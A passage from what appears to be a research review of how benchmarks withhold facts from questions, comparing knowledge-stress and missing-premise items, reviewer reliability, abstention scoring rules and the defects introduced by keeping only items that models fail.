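The strict results also make the method look somewhat better than it is. Jain and Garimella changed the instructions after seeing which benchmarks had gone badly, then compared the new scores with the old direct-judgment scores.

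Deleting passages also makes the test easy. Han and colleagues found that surface features alone usually reveal the deletion. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) makes a similar point about fact checking, where how researchers construct the insufficient cases limits what a good score can show. If a writer withholds one short fact instead, the gap may be much harder to notice. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether models can detect omitted text, models did worse when there were fewer omissions.

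For knowledge-stress items, the method has a more basic problem. Its last step checks whether particular information is absent, but a source can lack that information and still determine the answer. In the one-county version of the Venn item, the model would probably name Tarrick's county as the missing information. The verifier might find no statement of it and return "insufficient", although the answer follows by elimination. This mistake lets shortcuts into a benchmark. Jain and Garimella don't test for it systematically with their deletions, because they label a source insufficient without checking for other ways to reach the answer.

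### Reviewers who already know the fact

Jain and Garimella removed every question that GPT-4o could answer without a source, so that the model couldn't fill gaps from memory. This was sensible, but it means we can learn little from their results about reviewers who know the missing fact.

Puzzles from linguistics competitions come closer to testing this. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used 53 puzzles that give example sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, from which the solver must work out how to translate others. They deleted one example from each puzzle. In a Pali puzzle, for instance, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two of the questions need it.

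A program chose which example sentences to delete. It counted a question as damaged if a word in the question or its gold answer occurred only in the deleted example. By this rule, 46 of the puzzles had at least one sentence that the questions depended on. Three models then received each original puzzle, its answer key and the shortened version, and judged whether the answers could still be derived.

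| Judge | Damaged puzzles identified (of 46) | Undamaged puzzles wrongly rejected (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 | 0 |

The judges therefore missed between 28% and 50% of the damaged puzzles, even though they could compare the two versions. Some of these misses may have been correct judgments, since a solver can sometimes build a missing word from parts that occur elsewhere. The judges may also have known something about the languages, or accepted the answers because they had the answer key. Giving them the puzzles without the key would help separate these explanations.

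Majmudar and Filatova considered using human experts instead, but experts are costly, and one who already knows the grammar of a language can't easily tell whether the examples alone would have revealed it. A novice doesn't have this problem but may overlook a valid derivation.

Psychologists call the human version of this the curse of knowledge. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment in which people estimated the chances of different outcomes of President Nixon's visit to the Soviet Union. Once they knew what had happened, they remembered their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. According to a review in *Political polarization*, safety inspectors can wrongly assume that site supervisors already know best practices. These studies concern what people think others know, or what they think they used to know. Based on them, a reviewer who knows the county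 of Meitner's grave is likely to misjudge whether the source is enough, but the studies don't measure how often this happens.

The evidence for language models is more direct, though some of it is old. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) paired statements with random premises that didn't support them. Models were more likely to say a statement followed from its premise if they already took the statement to be true. On *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a Korean legal benchmark, models did well when they had every relevant provision and much worse when some were missing. The researchers suspect the models fell back on their own knowledge of the law.

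Models can even rely on memory over the answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models mark answers against a reference answer, which was sometimes replaced with a wrong one. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Newer models don't always do better, since Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3% on the same set. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. But a missing fact contradicts nothing, so a reviewer has less reason to notice the problem, and GPT-5.4 overlooked half of the damaged language puzzles.

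Reviewers can also fill gaps with a plausible rule. In one example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of formal proofs, a proof concludes that something is controlled because it is operational and has dispensers, without citing the rule that links those properties to being controlled. A proof-checking program rejected the step, but the language models judging it accepted it. A model reviewing the Venn item might similarly accept that Tarrick is in Ashmere if the gold answer is "Ashmere" and nothing in the source contradicts it.

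### When a made-up premise fills the gap

A model can notice a gap and still fill it. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested this with school math problems. Each problem had a new question that its text couldn't answer, with an invented premise attached. Some premises were irrelevant, and others supplied a number the model could use.

In one pair, the problem involves a person called Jones and 14 objects but doesn't mention money, and it supports neither of the two premises. When given the premise that Jones was born in Ohio, the model answered that it could not determine the total in dollars because the problem had no financial information. When given the premise that Jones sells each object for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

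Madiraju gave four models 150 problems of each type. A response could both point out the gap and give an answer, so the two measures don't add up to 100%. These are the results, in percent, when the premise was about someone named in the problem:

| Model | Points out the gap: irrelevant premise | Points out the gap: usable premise | Answers: irrelevant premise | Answers: usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
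| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3 | 55.3 | 36.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3 | 47.3 | 46.7 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7 | 74.0 | 18.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7 | 78.7 | 23.3 | 48.7 |

A usable premise made models 8 to 30 points less likely to point out the gap and 9 to 37 points more likely to answer. These figures include premises about people who were not in the problem. The effect on pointing out the gap was smaller in the larger models of each family, but it didn't disappear.

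Accepting the invented premise isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who says "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" normally wants the listener to accept the price, and the models weren't told to reject premises that the problem didn't support. Madiraju acknowledges this. But on passages about history, models sometimes wrote that the passage stated the invented premise, and accepting a premise for the sake of argument doesn't explain that.

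No one has tested how models handle invented premises when told to use only the source, but a related experiment suggests that the instruction matters a great deal. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave models questions that their reference material covered only in part. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to stay within the material reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. A designer should therefore give reviewers this instruction. More elaborate instructions may lower accuracy. When Madiraju had Gemma-4-E2B label each question as one to answer, query or reject, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%.

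Madiraju also had the models judge worked solutions, some with a necessary step deleted. The models accepted 78–99% of the incomplete solutions. But Madiraju asked them only whether the answer followed, and a reader can often infer a deleted calculation from the lines around it. The result shows that these models rarely object to an omission, which is a weakness in a reviewer, but it doesn't show that they accept answers that don't follow. All four models are also far smaller than the best current ones.

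### How often generated questions are faulty

Reviews are more thorough when people also check the facts behind the questions. Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026), in *DRBENCHER*, did this for a whole generated benchmark. A typical question describes a mountain without naming it and asks for a calculation that needs its height. A program computes the gold answer from a database, and a language model writes the question. The pipeline checks each clue against Wikipedia, then discards questions that it flags as ambiguous or that the generating model can solve.

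Human annotators reviewed the 354 questions that remained, with the gold answer, the computation and the Wikipedia articles in front of them. The first author settled the final verdicts. Only 268 questions, or 76%, were valid. The other 86 had these faults:

| Fault | Questions | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or incorrect database entry | 30 | 35% |
| Ambiguous question, or a description that fits several things | 24 | 28% |
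| Clue invented or overstated by the language model | 19 | 22% |
| Wrong person, place or thing identified | 9 | 10% |
| Clue that belongs to a related thing | 4 | 5% |

Most of the outdated entries were in financial questions, because company figures change every quarter. Without the database errors, 84% of the questions would have been valid. In one overstated clue, the model turned a database record of a compound being found in an organism into a claim that the organism produces it.

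The annotators often disagreed. On 159 questions that two people reviewed, they gave the same verdict 76% of the time, and their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect. They mostly agreed about outdated data and disagreed about ambiguity and invented clues. The 76% validity figure therefore depends partly on the first author's judgment.

It is still far below StressEval's human ratings, in which annotators found every sampled item unambiguous in four of five splits. Identifying an unnamed thing from clues leaves more room for ambiguity, which may explain some of the difference. But the *DRBENCHER* annotators also had much more material to check each question against, and they found ambiguous questions that an automatic filter had passed.

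Their two criteria, correct identification and clarity, don't cover dependence. If a solver could recognize the mountain from one clue and ignore the others, the question would still count as valid. The 24% of questions with faults therefore excludes those that are correct and clear but don't require every intended fact.

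## What counts as a right answer when a fact is withheld

Reviewers can agree that a source lacks a needed fact and still disagree about how a solver should respond. The solver should supply the fact from memory in a knowledge-stress item, but abstain or ask for the missing information in a missing-premise item. The same response can therefore get full marks on one type of item and none on the other.

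### When each rule is fair

The fair rule depends on whether the fact exists, whether a solver could know it, and what the instructions allow. The table applies these conditions to four withheld facts, including the number of eggs in the QuestBench example.

| Withheld fact | Does it exist? | Could a model know it? | Right response if outside knowledge is allowed | Right response if only the source is allowed |
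|---|---|---|---|---|
| The county of Meitner's Bramley | Yes | Yes | "Hampshire" | Abstain or ask |
| Why a certain person quit a job | Yes | No | Abstain or ask | Abstain or ask |
| How many eggs Janet started with | No | No | Abstain or ask | Abstain or ask |
| The county of Tarrick | No | No | Abstain or ask | Abstain or ask |

Expecting an answer from memory is fair in only one of these eight cases. If the instructions don't mention outside knowledge, "Hampshire" and "the source doesn't give the county" are both reasonable responses to the Meitner item. A marker who accepts only one is partly testing whether solvers can guess what the test writer wanted.

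A model that doesn't know the county can't give the right answer even when outside knowledge is allowed. Giving it no credit is fair in a test of what it knows. But "I don't know" and a wrong guess such as "Surrey" then both score zero, although most users would much rather get "I don't know".

### "Cannot be determined" in StressEval

Chen and colleagues require the facts missing from their graph items to be true, so a solver can normally know them. The instructions are more of a problem. One printed example begins "Answer the following questions using the information in the knowledge graph triples", where a triple is a single fact in the graph, such as Jaxon Bieber's place of birth. It asks for the brother of the composer of "Thought Of You". The graph names Justin Bieber as the composer and gives Jaxon Bieber's birthplace and gender, but nothing in it shows that the two are brothers.

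GPT-5.2 replied "Cannot be determined". The gold answer is Jaxon Bieber, so the pipeline marked the reply wrong and attributed the error to missing knowledge. But according to the item's difficulty card, the graph doesn't link the two as brothers, so the reply was correct for a solver that may use only the graph.

GPT-5.2 may not have known who Justin Bieber's brother is, or it may have known and held back because of the instruction. Only a lack of knowledge would count as knowledge-stress. GPT-5.2 was more likely following the instruction, because a great deal of text about Justin Bieber's family is available to train on. Asking it the question without the graph would have helped to settle this, but Chen and colleagues describe no such check.

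The new item built from this failure has the same instruction. It describes someone only as male and born in Canada, asks for that person's sibling, and has Justin Bieber as the gold answer. A solver that keeps to the graph will again get no credit. For a solver that uses outside knowledge, "Jaxon Bieber" is just as good an answer, because Justin Bieber is also a man born in Canada.

Models differ in how strictly they follow such instructions, so their ranking on these items may partly reflect that difference. Doubao's score of 1.9% on the graph knowledge-stress items could mean that it lacks most of the withheld facts or that it hardly ever uses facts from outside the graph.

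There is still a good case for StressEval's marking. The instruction is to use the triples, but it doesn't forbid using anything else, and in another printed graph item the triples are given "to help you answer". People who ask a search system a question usually want the answer, even if the search missed a page. In another printed item, the solver must recall that the scientist Robert Hooke studied at Oxford, then find in the graph that Gatwick is a nearby airport. A model that combines the two facts is more useful than one that declines. If abstaining earned credit on knowledge-stress items, a model could get a perfect score on them by declining every question.

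These are good reasons to give abstentions no credit in a test of recall, but they don't justify treating an abstention as evidence that the model lacks the fact. Chen and colleagues could avoid most of the problem by telling solvers that outside knowledge is allowed and by reporting abstentions separately from wrong answers.

Abstaining is a mistake when the source has enough information to answer the question. For table items, Chen and colleagues instruct the analyzing model to classify an unjustified "unknown" as a reasoning error, which is fair because the solver could have worked out the answer from the table.

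### Models that notice a gap and answer anyway

Research on missing premises mostly uses math problems, where no solver could know the missing number. An early study, *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives a definition of a missing-premise problem that is nearly the same as the earlier definition of dependence, but also includes problems left with no valid answer.

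They made four sets of such problems:

- 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"
- 300 simple word problems with mismatched questions, such as a story about cookies that ends by asking about pencils
- 582 problems from GSM8K, each with one number removed
- 58 competition problems, each with one necessary premise removed

On the GSM8K problems, GPT-4o abstained 46.9% of the time and used about as many words as on complete problems. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, abstained only 16.5% of the time, and its responses grew from 1,226 tokens to 3,246. OpenAI's o1 also wrote more than twice as much, but it abstained 55.7% of the time, so lengthy reasoning didn't always prevent abstention.

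DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the question could be answered in 95.5% of its responses to these problems, on average by the second step of its reasoning. Fan and colleagues conclude that such models can find the gap but don't trust their own judgment. However, expressing doubt isn't the same as concluding that a question can't be answered, and a model that doubts every question would also score highly on this measure.

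These models are now old, but Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) still found the problem in the open models they tested a year later, in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. (They are not the group that built SynthWorlds.) Using questions in math, history, science and medicine, they measured separately how often a model detected missing information while reasoning and how often it abstained in its final answer.

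They also tried two remedies. One was a prompt that told the model to check first whether it had all the information it needed. The other was extra training that taught the model to start by writing whether it judges the question answerable, and to stop there if it doesn't. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Version | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Abstained after noticing | Correct on complete questions |
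|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | Original | 45.3 | 18.6 | 41.1 | 91.8 |
| | Prompted | 56.5 | 52.7 | 93.3 | 89.1 |
| | Trained | 88.7 | 88.5 | 99.8 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Original | 52.9 | 21.1 | 40.0 | 97.5 |
| | Prompted | 72.8 | 65.8 | 90.4 | 94.0 |
| | Trained | 72.9 | 72.4 | 99.3 | 93.4 |

The original models answered about 60% of the questions where they had noticed a gap. The prompt alone cut this to less than 10%, which suggests that they had often answered because they treated the task as requiring an answer. Training helped DeepSeek notice many more gaps, but it helped Qwen no more than the prompt did.

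Both remedies somewhat reduce accuracy on complete questions. The prompted models still answered nearly all of these questions but got more wrong, while the trained models declined 5–8% of them. The training reward is meant to limit such refusals. Its main part gives 1 point for abstaining on an incomplete question or correctly answering a complete one, 0 for a wrong answer, and −1 for abstaining on a complete question.

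Suppose a model assigns probability q to a question being complete, and probability p to solving it if it is complete. Answering scores pq on average, and abstaining scores (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q, so abstaining is better only if q is below 1 / (2 + p). When p is 1, the model should abstain only if it estimates that the question is more than twice as likely to be incomplete as complete.

Gu and colleagues want to remove the failure in which a model detects a gap in a missing-premise item and then answers anyway, but the same behaviour can be correct on a knowledge-stress item. A model that detects that the source omits Bramley's county, recalls that this Bramley is in Hampshire and answers "Hampshire" has done what the question writer intended. A model trained always to stop at a gap would probably get no credit for that item.

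### Five kinds of response

Abstaining is only one of the useful things a solver can do about a gap. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, separate five kinds of response and give each a reward for use in training. Here they are for the problem in which Janet eats one of an unknown number of eggs:

| Kind of response | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "How many eggs did Janet start with?" | 1.0 |
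| Conditional answer | "If she started with n eggs, she has n − 1 left." | 0.6 |
| Abstention | "There isn't enough information." | 0.3 |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming she started with twelve, she has 11 left." | −0.3 |
| Silent invention | "She has 11 eggs left." | −1.0 |

The last two responses give the same number, but the one that states its assumption shows the reader where the number came from. A rule that rewards only abstention would score both zero, and might score the conditional answer zero too.

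To test the scheme, Tong and colleagues built a benchmark of 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises, which three people checked. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers to complete problems, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on this benchmark from 22.8 to 8.7. Training with the five rewards raised it to 51.7. On complete GSM8K problems, the model trained with the five rewards scored 91.5%, slightly below the ordinarily trained model's 93.9%.

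They also compared their method with training that simply rewards "I don't know" on unanswerable questions. The table gives both trained models' scores on UMWP and SUM, two sets of unanswerable math problems.

| Training | UMWP, abstention score | UMWP, five-way score | SUM, abstention score | SUM, five-way score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for "I don't know" | 95.2 | 45.7 | 91.2 | 43.0 |
| Rewarded on the five-way scale | 91.3 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 46.9 |

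Each model did better under the rule that matched its training, so the choice of rule determined which model scored higher. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that using the same five categories for training and scoring favors their method. The reward values also reflect their own judgment of what is helpful. Asking a question is a good response when someone is there to answer it, but no one is there in a benchmark that sends each model a single message, so a conditional answer may well be more useful.

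A conditional answer to the Venn item would give almost no information ("the county that Tarrick is in"), but one to the Meitner item could be very helpful, because a solver can list the four Bramleys and the county of each.

### Missing facts in unemployment claims

In some jobs, abstaining is part of the procedure. For *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Afane, Ouyang and colleagues worked with Colorado's labor department on questions about unemployment benefits. An official who lacks a legally required fact, such as whether a worker objected to a pay cut, is supposed to find it out before deciding. The fact exists, but no model could have learned it in training.

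Their benchmark has 250 questions. They withheld one to four critical facts from 56% of the questions, making "inconclusive" the right answer. Four systems received the relevant law and official guidance with every question. They correctly decided 84–90% of the complete cases but recognized only 15% of the incomplete ones as inconclusive on average. Incomplete cases were hardest to recognize when only one fact was missing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized just 7% of those. It wrongly denied benefits in 68% of all the incomplete cases, although none of them included a disqualifying fact.

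The prompt probably explains part of this. It told the systems to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph" and didn't mention that a case might be inconclusive. A system that always decided was doing as it was told, just as GPT-5.2 may have been when it declined the Bieber question. Afane and colleagues then tried a longer prompt, which told the systems to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing. These are the percentages of correct responses under both prompts:

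| System | Complete cases, short prompt | Complete cases, long prompt | Incomplete cases, short prompt | Incomplete cases, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 90 | 8 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 88 | 15 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 68 | 30 | 90 |

Every system recognized far more incomplete cases, but GPT-5.2 also began to withhold decisions that it should have made. A benchmark with only incomplete cases would not have shown these errors and would have ranked GPT-5.2 far ahead of the others. Claude improved on both complete and incomplete cases, so the errors aren't inevitable.

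The best results came from a longer procedure in which one model call lists the facts the law requires, another checks each against the case, and a third reviews the result. With Claude, it was right on 89% of both complete and incomplete cases. The procedure relies on official guidance that specifies which facts matter, and few question answering benchmarks have anything similar. For a knowledge-stress item, a list of needed facts could also be a strong hint.

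### Rewarding models for stopping

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, the newest of these studies. They recruited 126 people and analyzed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person saw examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, then judged six new ones and explained each judgment. Participants recognized unanswerable questions more often than chance, though less reliably than answerable ones, and spent about as long on both kinds.

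Reasoning models did worse than people at recognizing unanswerable questions, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. They typically noted the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. Versions of the same models without the extra reasoning training abstained more reliably.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained four small models with a reward for stopping soon after they notice a gap:

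reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that notes missing information. A model that notes the gap in sentence 10 of 40 and then rightly abstains gets 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences instead, it gets about 0.92.

After training, the models recognized an average of 17.5 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions (the abstract gives 14.7%). Their reasoning was 44% shorter, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. With a plain penalty for length, that accuracy fell by about 9 points, so where the reasoning stops matters as well as its length.

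People and models also fill gaps differently when they do answer. A person asked who the prime minister is may name the one in their own country. A model is more likely to estimate a missing number, for instance by assuming a typical number of students on a campus.

### Ten responses under three rules

Suppose two models each respond to the Meitner item five times, with no instruction about outside knowledge. Model A nearly always commits to an answer, and model B is more cautious. The recall rule gives a point for "Hampshire" and nothing for any other response. The abstention rule gives a point for declining or asking. The third rule, Tong and colleagues' five-way scale, has no category for a correctly recalled fact, so a bare "Hampshire" counts here as silent invention. The table shows the mark for each response, and the totals weight each mark by how often the model gave that response.

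| Model | Response | Times | Recall | Abstention | Five-way scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Hampshire" | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| A | "Surrey" | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| A | "Assuming this is the Bramley in Surrey, Surrey" | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| **A** | **Total** | **5** | **3** | **0** | **−4.3** |
| B | "Hampshire" | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| B | "The source doesn't give the county" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
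| B | "Which Bramley is this?" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | "Hampshire if it's the one near Basingstoke, Surrey if it's the one near Guildford" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **B** | **Total** | **5** | **1** | **3** | **1.2** |

With the same responses, Model A wins 3–1 under the recall rule and loses 3–0 under the abstention rule. It also loses heavily on the five-way scale, which penalizes its three correct answers as much as it would an invented number in a math problem. If the recall rule deducted a point for each wrong answer, the two models would tie at 1 point each.

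Model B gave the right county once, so it may have had the answer stored and declined to give it the other four times. The recall rule would still record four failures, and a pipeline like StressEval's could treat each one as a missing fact.

A researcher can separate knowledge from caution by asking each question twice, once inviting outside knowledge and once forbidding it. A model that answers "Hampshire" the first time and abstains the second knows the county and follows instructions. If it answers "Hampshire" both times, it knows the county but ignores the restriction. If it abstains both times, it probably doesn't know, although it may just be very cautious. Requiring a best guess would help to tell which. The same test would show whether GPT-5.2 knew the name of Justin Bieber's brother.

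## Why dependence is hard to enforce automatically

Chen and colleagues generated 1,929 items and had people rate only a sample. For the rest, their pipeline had to make sure by itself that each knowledge-stress question depends on its missing fact. Five problems stand in the way:

1. One overlooked way to the answer is enough to break dependence, so a check has to rule out all of them.
2. Nobody can list all the background knowledge that solvers bring to a question.
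3. The models that write, review and answer the questions may know the same things and miss the same things.
4. Keeping the items that models fail also keeps broken items.
5. Later models learn the withheld fact.

If all five are real, no automatic check can guarantee that a question about the real world depends on a particular fact. Even without that guarantee, most generated items could still be sound.

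### One overlooked route is enough

A reviewer can show that a question doesn't depend on a fact by finding one way to derive the answer without it. To show that the question does depend on the fact, the reviewer has to rule out every such derivation. A question generator has the derivation it used to build the question, but no list of the alternatives that would need to be ruled out.

Many pipelines use a model's failure in place of that list. *Demystifying deep search* (2025), a benchmark of questions that need several Wikipedia pages, removes each piece of evidence in turn and counts it as necessary if a model no longer gives the right answer. Human annotators then spend two or three minutes trying to answer each question with and without the evidence.

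*VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark of search questions about images, is more careful. It turns the clues into a graph and removes them one at a time. A clue counts as necessary only if, without it, the remaining clues no longer identify the answer and a model no longer finds it. Both conditions are required because a model's failure alone "does not establish necessity". However, the graph contains only the facts that the designers put in it.

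*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models need the facts that benchmarks mark as necessary. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly with the full source, removed the evidence for one step, and asked again. On average across three current models, this prevented a right answer only 27.4% of the time on MuSiQue, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16.6% on HotpotQA. Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text made almost no difference to accuracy.

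Models' memory explains part of this, since the questions are about real people and places. When Tao and colleagues gave the entities in 73 MuSiQue questions invented names and rewrote the evidence, the share of cases in which models needed a supposedly necessary fact rose from 23.3% to 57.9%. Models still didn't need the fact in about four cases out of ten.

Other routes to the answer may be rare when the facts are chosen well. Annotators for *STRAND* (2026), a benchmark about following objects through videos, looked for a second set of facts that would also give the answer and found one for only 5.8% of the questions. When three annotators independently picked the smallest set of facts sufficient to answer each of 100 questions, they all chose the same set for 92.

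Annotators can only record the ways of answering a question that they notice. Their agreement shows that the intended way is the obvious one, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. A benchmark with shortcuts in 6% of its items is still useful for comparing models.

### Background knowledge has no list

Whether a question requires a fact also depends on what solvers may assume. Even experts writing for other experts get this wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions from six physics benchmarks. The reviewers counted a missing assumption as a defect if a solver needed it and couldn't infer it with certainty from the question. They repaired some questions by adding a boundary condition or stating a convention.

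The opposite mistake is to leave in a detail that seems harmless but is a clue to someone with the right background. This is more damaging for a knowledge-stress item. If the source for the Meitner item mentioned that the village is a short drive from Basingstoke, anyone who knows southern England could name the county.

Software that hides names has the same difficulty. *Knowledgeless Language Models* reports that its name-detection program missed 10–13% of the names in the training text. The study also left dates, numbers and pronouns unchanged, so "she" still revealed a person's gender.

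These leaks did little harm there, because models trained on the text could recall almost no facts without a source. But those models had never learned about the real people. A model that has learned about Meitner's life might identify her from a date and a pronoun.

A designer can define background knowledge by a rule instead of listing it, as Gu and colleagues did when they excluded facts about named entities. The rule gives a definite answer to whether an item depends on a fact. But models also use facts that the rule excludes, so a dependence test based on the rule will pass items that a model can answer without being given the missing fact.

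### Shared knowledge and blind spots

Chen and colleagues report using GPT-5.2 throughout their pipeline, presumably including the two reviews. If GPT-5.2 missed a shortcut when writing a question, it may well miss it again when reviewing the question. Gemini 3 Pro, which has different knowledge, might then find the shortcut.

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same faulty items. Suppose each misses 30% of them. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% will get past both. If they miss exactly the same items, 30% will still get past both, because the second reviewer will catch nothing new.

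Using models from different companies doesn't fully solve this. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to look for wrong labels in image benchmarks, and counted a label as wrong only if both models flagged it. On ImageNet photos that other models tended to get wrong, they found 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, a set of photos chosen because a classifier had got them wrong, a human annotator found about 14 wrong labels among 140 photos, and the two models together found one of them.

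Requiring both models to agree makes them look worse at catching faults than they would in StressEval, where either reviewer can reject an item. On a larger sample of ImageNet-A, at least one of the two models flagged 15.8% of the photos, while both flagged 4.0%. Letting either one reject an item would therefore catch more faults but also throw out more good items.

A designer can also give each role to a different model and add human review at the end. This is good practice, and StressEval's ranking of models stayed largely the same when other models wrote the questions. But a stable ranking doesn't show that the questions are sound, since a fault they share could affect all the tested models in much the same way.

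The reviewers' instructions can also cause shared errors, because reviewers who apply the same poor rule will make the same mistake, however many there are. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* reports that the most common source of wrong labels was a construction rule or automatic check that marked an answer as correct because it met a formal requirement.

### Selecting for failure also selects broken items

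Designers often make a benchmark harder by keeping only the items that a model fails. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 items are defective, for instance because the gold answer is wrong. The model fails 95% of the defective items and 30% of the sound ones, so the designer keeps about 48 defective items and 285 sound ones. Defective items now make up 14% of the benchmark.

Guo gives a general formula:

θ = πc / f

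Here π is the share of items that are defective at the start, c is the share of defective items the designer keeps, f is the share of all items kept, and θ is the share of kept items that are defective. In the example, θ is 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.3325, or about 0.14.

The result gets worse as models improve, because they fail fewer sound items but still fail the defective ones:

| Sound items that the model fails | Items kept out of 1,000 | Defective share of those kept |
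|---|---|---|
| 50% | 523 | 9% |
| 30% | 333 | 14% |
| 10% | 143 | 33% |
| 5% | 95 | 50% |

Guo measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of photos labeled by what they show. People had relabeled its 50,000 validation photos, and judging by the new labels, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Of the study's 103 classifiers, one group of 66 all got the same 1,892 photos wrong, and 61% of these photos had a wrong original label. Only 11% were correctly labeled photos of a single object, which is what such a selection is meant to find.

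In VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about images, ten people answer each question and the most common answer becomes the official one. For 19% of the questions in Guo's sample, fewer than half of the ten gave the official answer. Among questions that all six tested models failed, the share was 66%. This disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the official answer is wrong, but it makes that answer a poor basis for marking a model wrong.

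The physics reviewers found an even higher share when they looked at questions from three benchmarks that draw on published exercises, where GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. They blamed the question, the gold answer or the marking in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in the other 4. In one case, the marking program gave the model no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the gold answer was √6P/18, which is the same amount. GPT-5.6-Sol is a very strong model, so it should be near the bottom row of the table above.

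*Humanity's Last Exam*, a large set of expert questions included only if leading models failed them, has had the same trouble. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version, cites a July 2025 estimate that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. When Ansari and colleagues excluded flawed physics questions and corrected the marking, GPT-5.6-Sol's physics score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

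Defective questions are less common in some other sets of failures. Kim and colleagues traced only 342 of 5,808 wrong answers (6%) on three Korean benchmarks to defective questions, though this share is low partly because the models also made many genuine mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, manually checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong gold answers. The other questions were either hard or required an image or another part of the exam that the models didn't have.

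Checking the kept items by hand can remove most of the problem. Guo took 5,735 photos that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had failed, and other models scored 22% on them. The same models scored 44% on the 444 photos where two independent relabelings confirmed the label and found nothing else in the picture, so the verified photos were still hard. In AdVQA, a benchmark of questions that had fooled a model, 10.5% of answers were disputed, a smaller share than in VQA v2, perhaps because AdVQA's designers had people remove invalid questions. People did the checking in both cases, so neither is an example of automatic enforcement.

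Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong removes some that have shortcuts, because a model that finds the shortcut answers correctly. But it also tends to keep questions whose gold answer is wrong, because correct responses to them are marked wrong.

StressEval selects from the seeds, not the finished items. GPT-5.2 failed only 11% of the seeds, which is low enough for defective seeds to matter a lot.

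### Later models learn the fact

A withheld fact about the real world is usually public, so newer models may learn it. MuSiQue became easier to answer without its paragraphs for this reason, and the effect is larger in other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o questions from FreeBaseQA, a 2019 benchmark meant to test whether systems can use a knowledge graph. GPT-4o answered 90.39% of them without the graph.

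Publishing the benchmark speeds this up, because the questions and gold answers can end up in training data. A model that has memorized "Winchester" as the answer to the question about Meitner's county town can answer it without K0, the source or any reasoning.

Facts also change, and then models with up-to-date knowledge lose credit, as on the question about Peru's president. Some items in a benchmark can therefore become too easy and others impossible, while the average score may hardly change.

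Knowledge-stress is defined by what a model can recall, so a question can lose that label when its behavioral dependence on a fact changes, even though its logical dependence stays the same.

It is more practical to keep generating new items, which Chen and colleagues claim as an advantage of their pipeline. *LiveBrowseComp* does this with recent events. New items solve ageing for a while, but each batch needs the same checks as the last, and scores on different batches are hard to compare.

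### StressEval's printed examples

Chen and colleagues print ten of their items, two for each split, and call them representative. These are the questions in shortened form:

| Split | Question | Gold answer | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, knowledge | Who directed the music video for the first single from an album about Scrooge McDuck? | Ville Lipiäinen | The source states the answer |
| Text, knowledge | Who wrote the novel behind Orson Welles's 1962 film? | Franz Kafka | The source states the answer |
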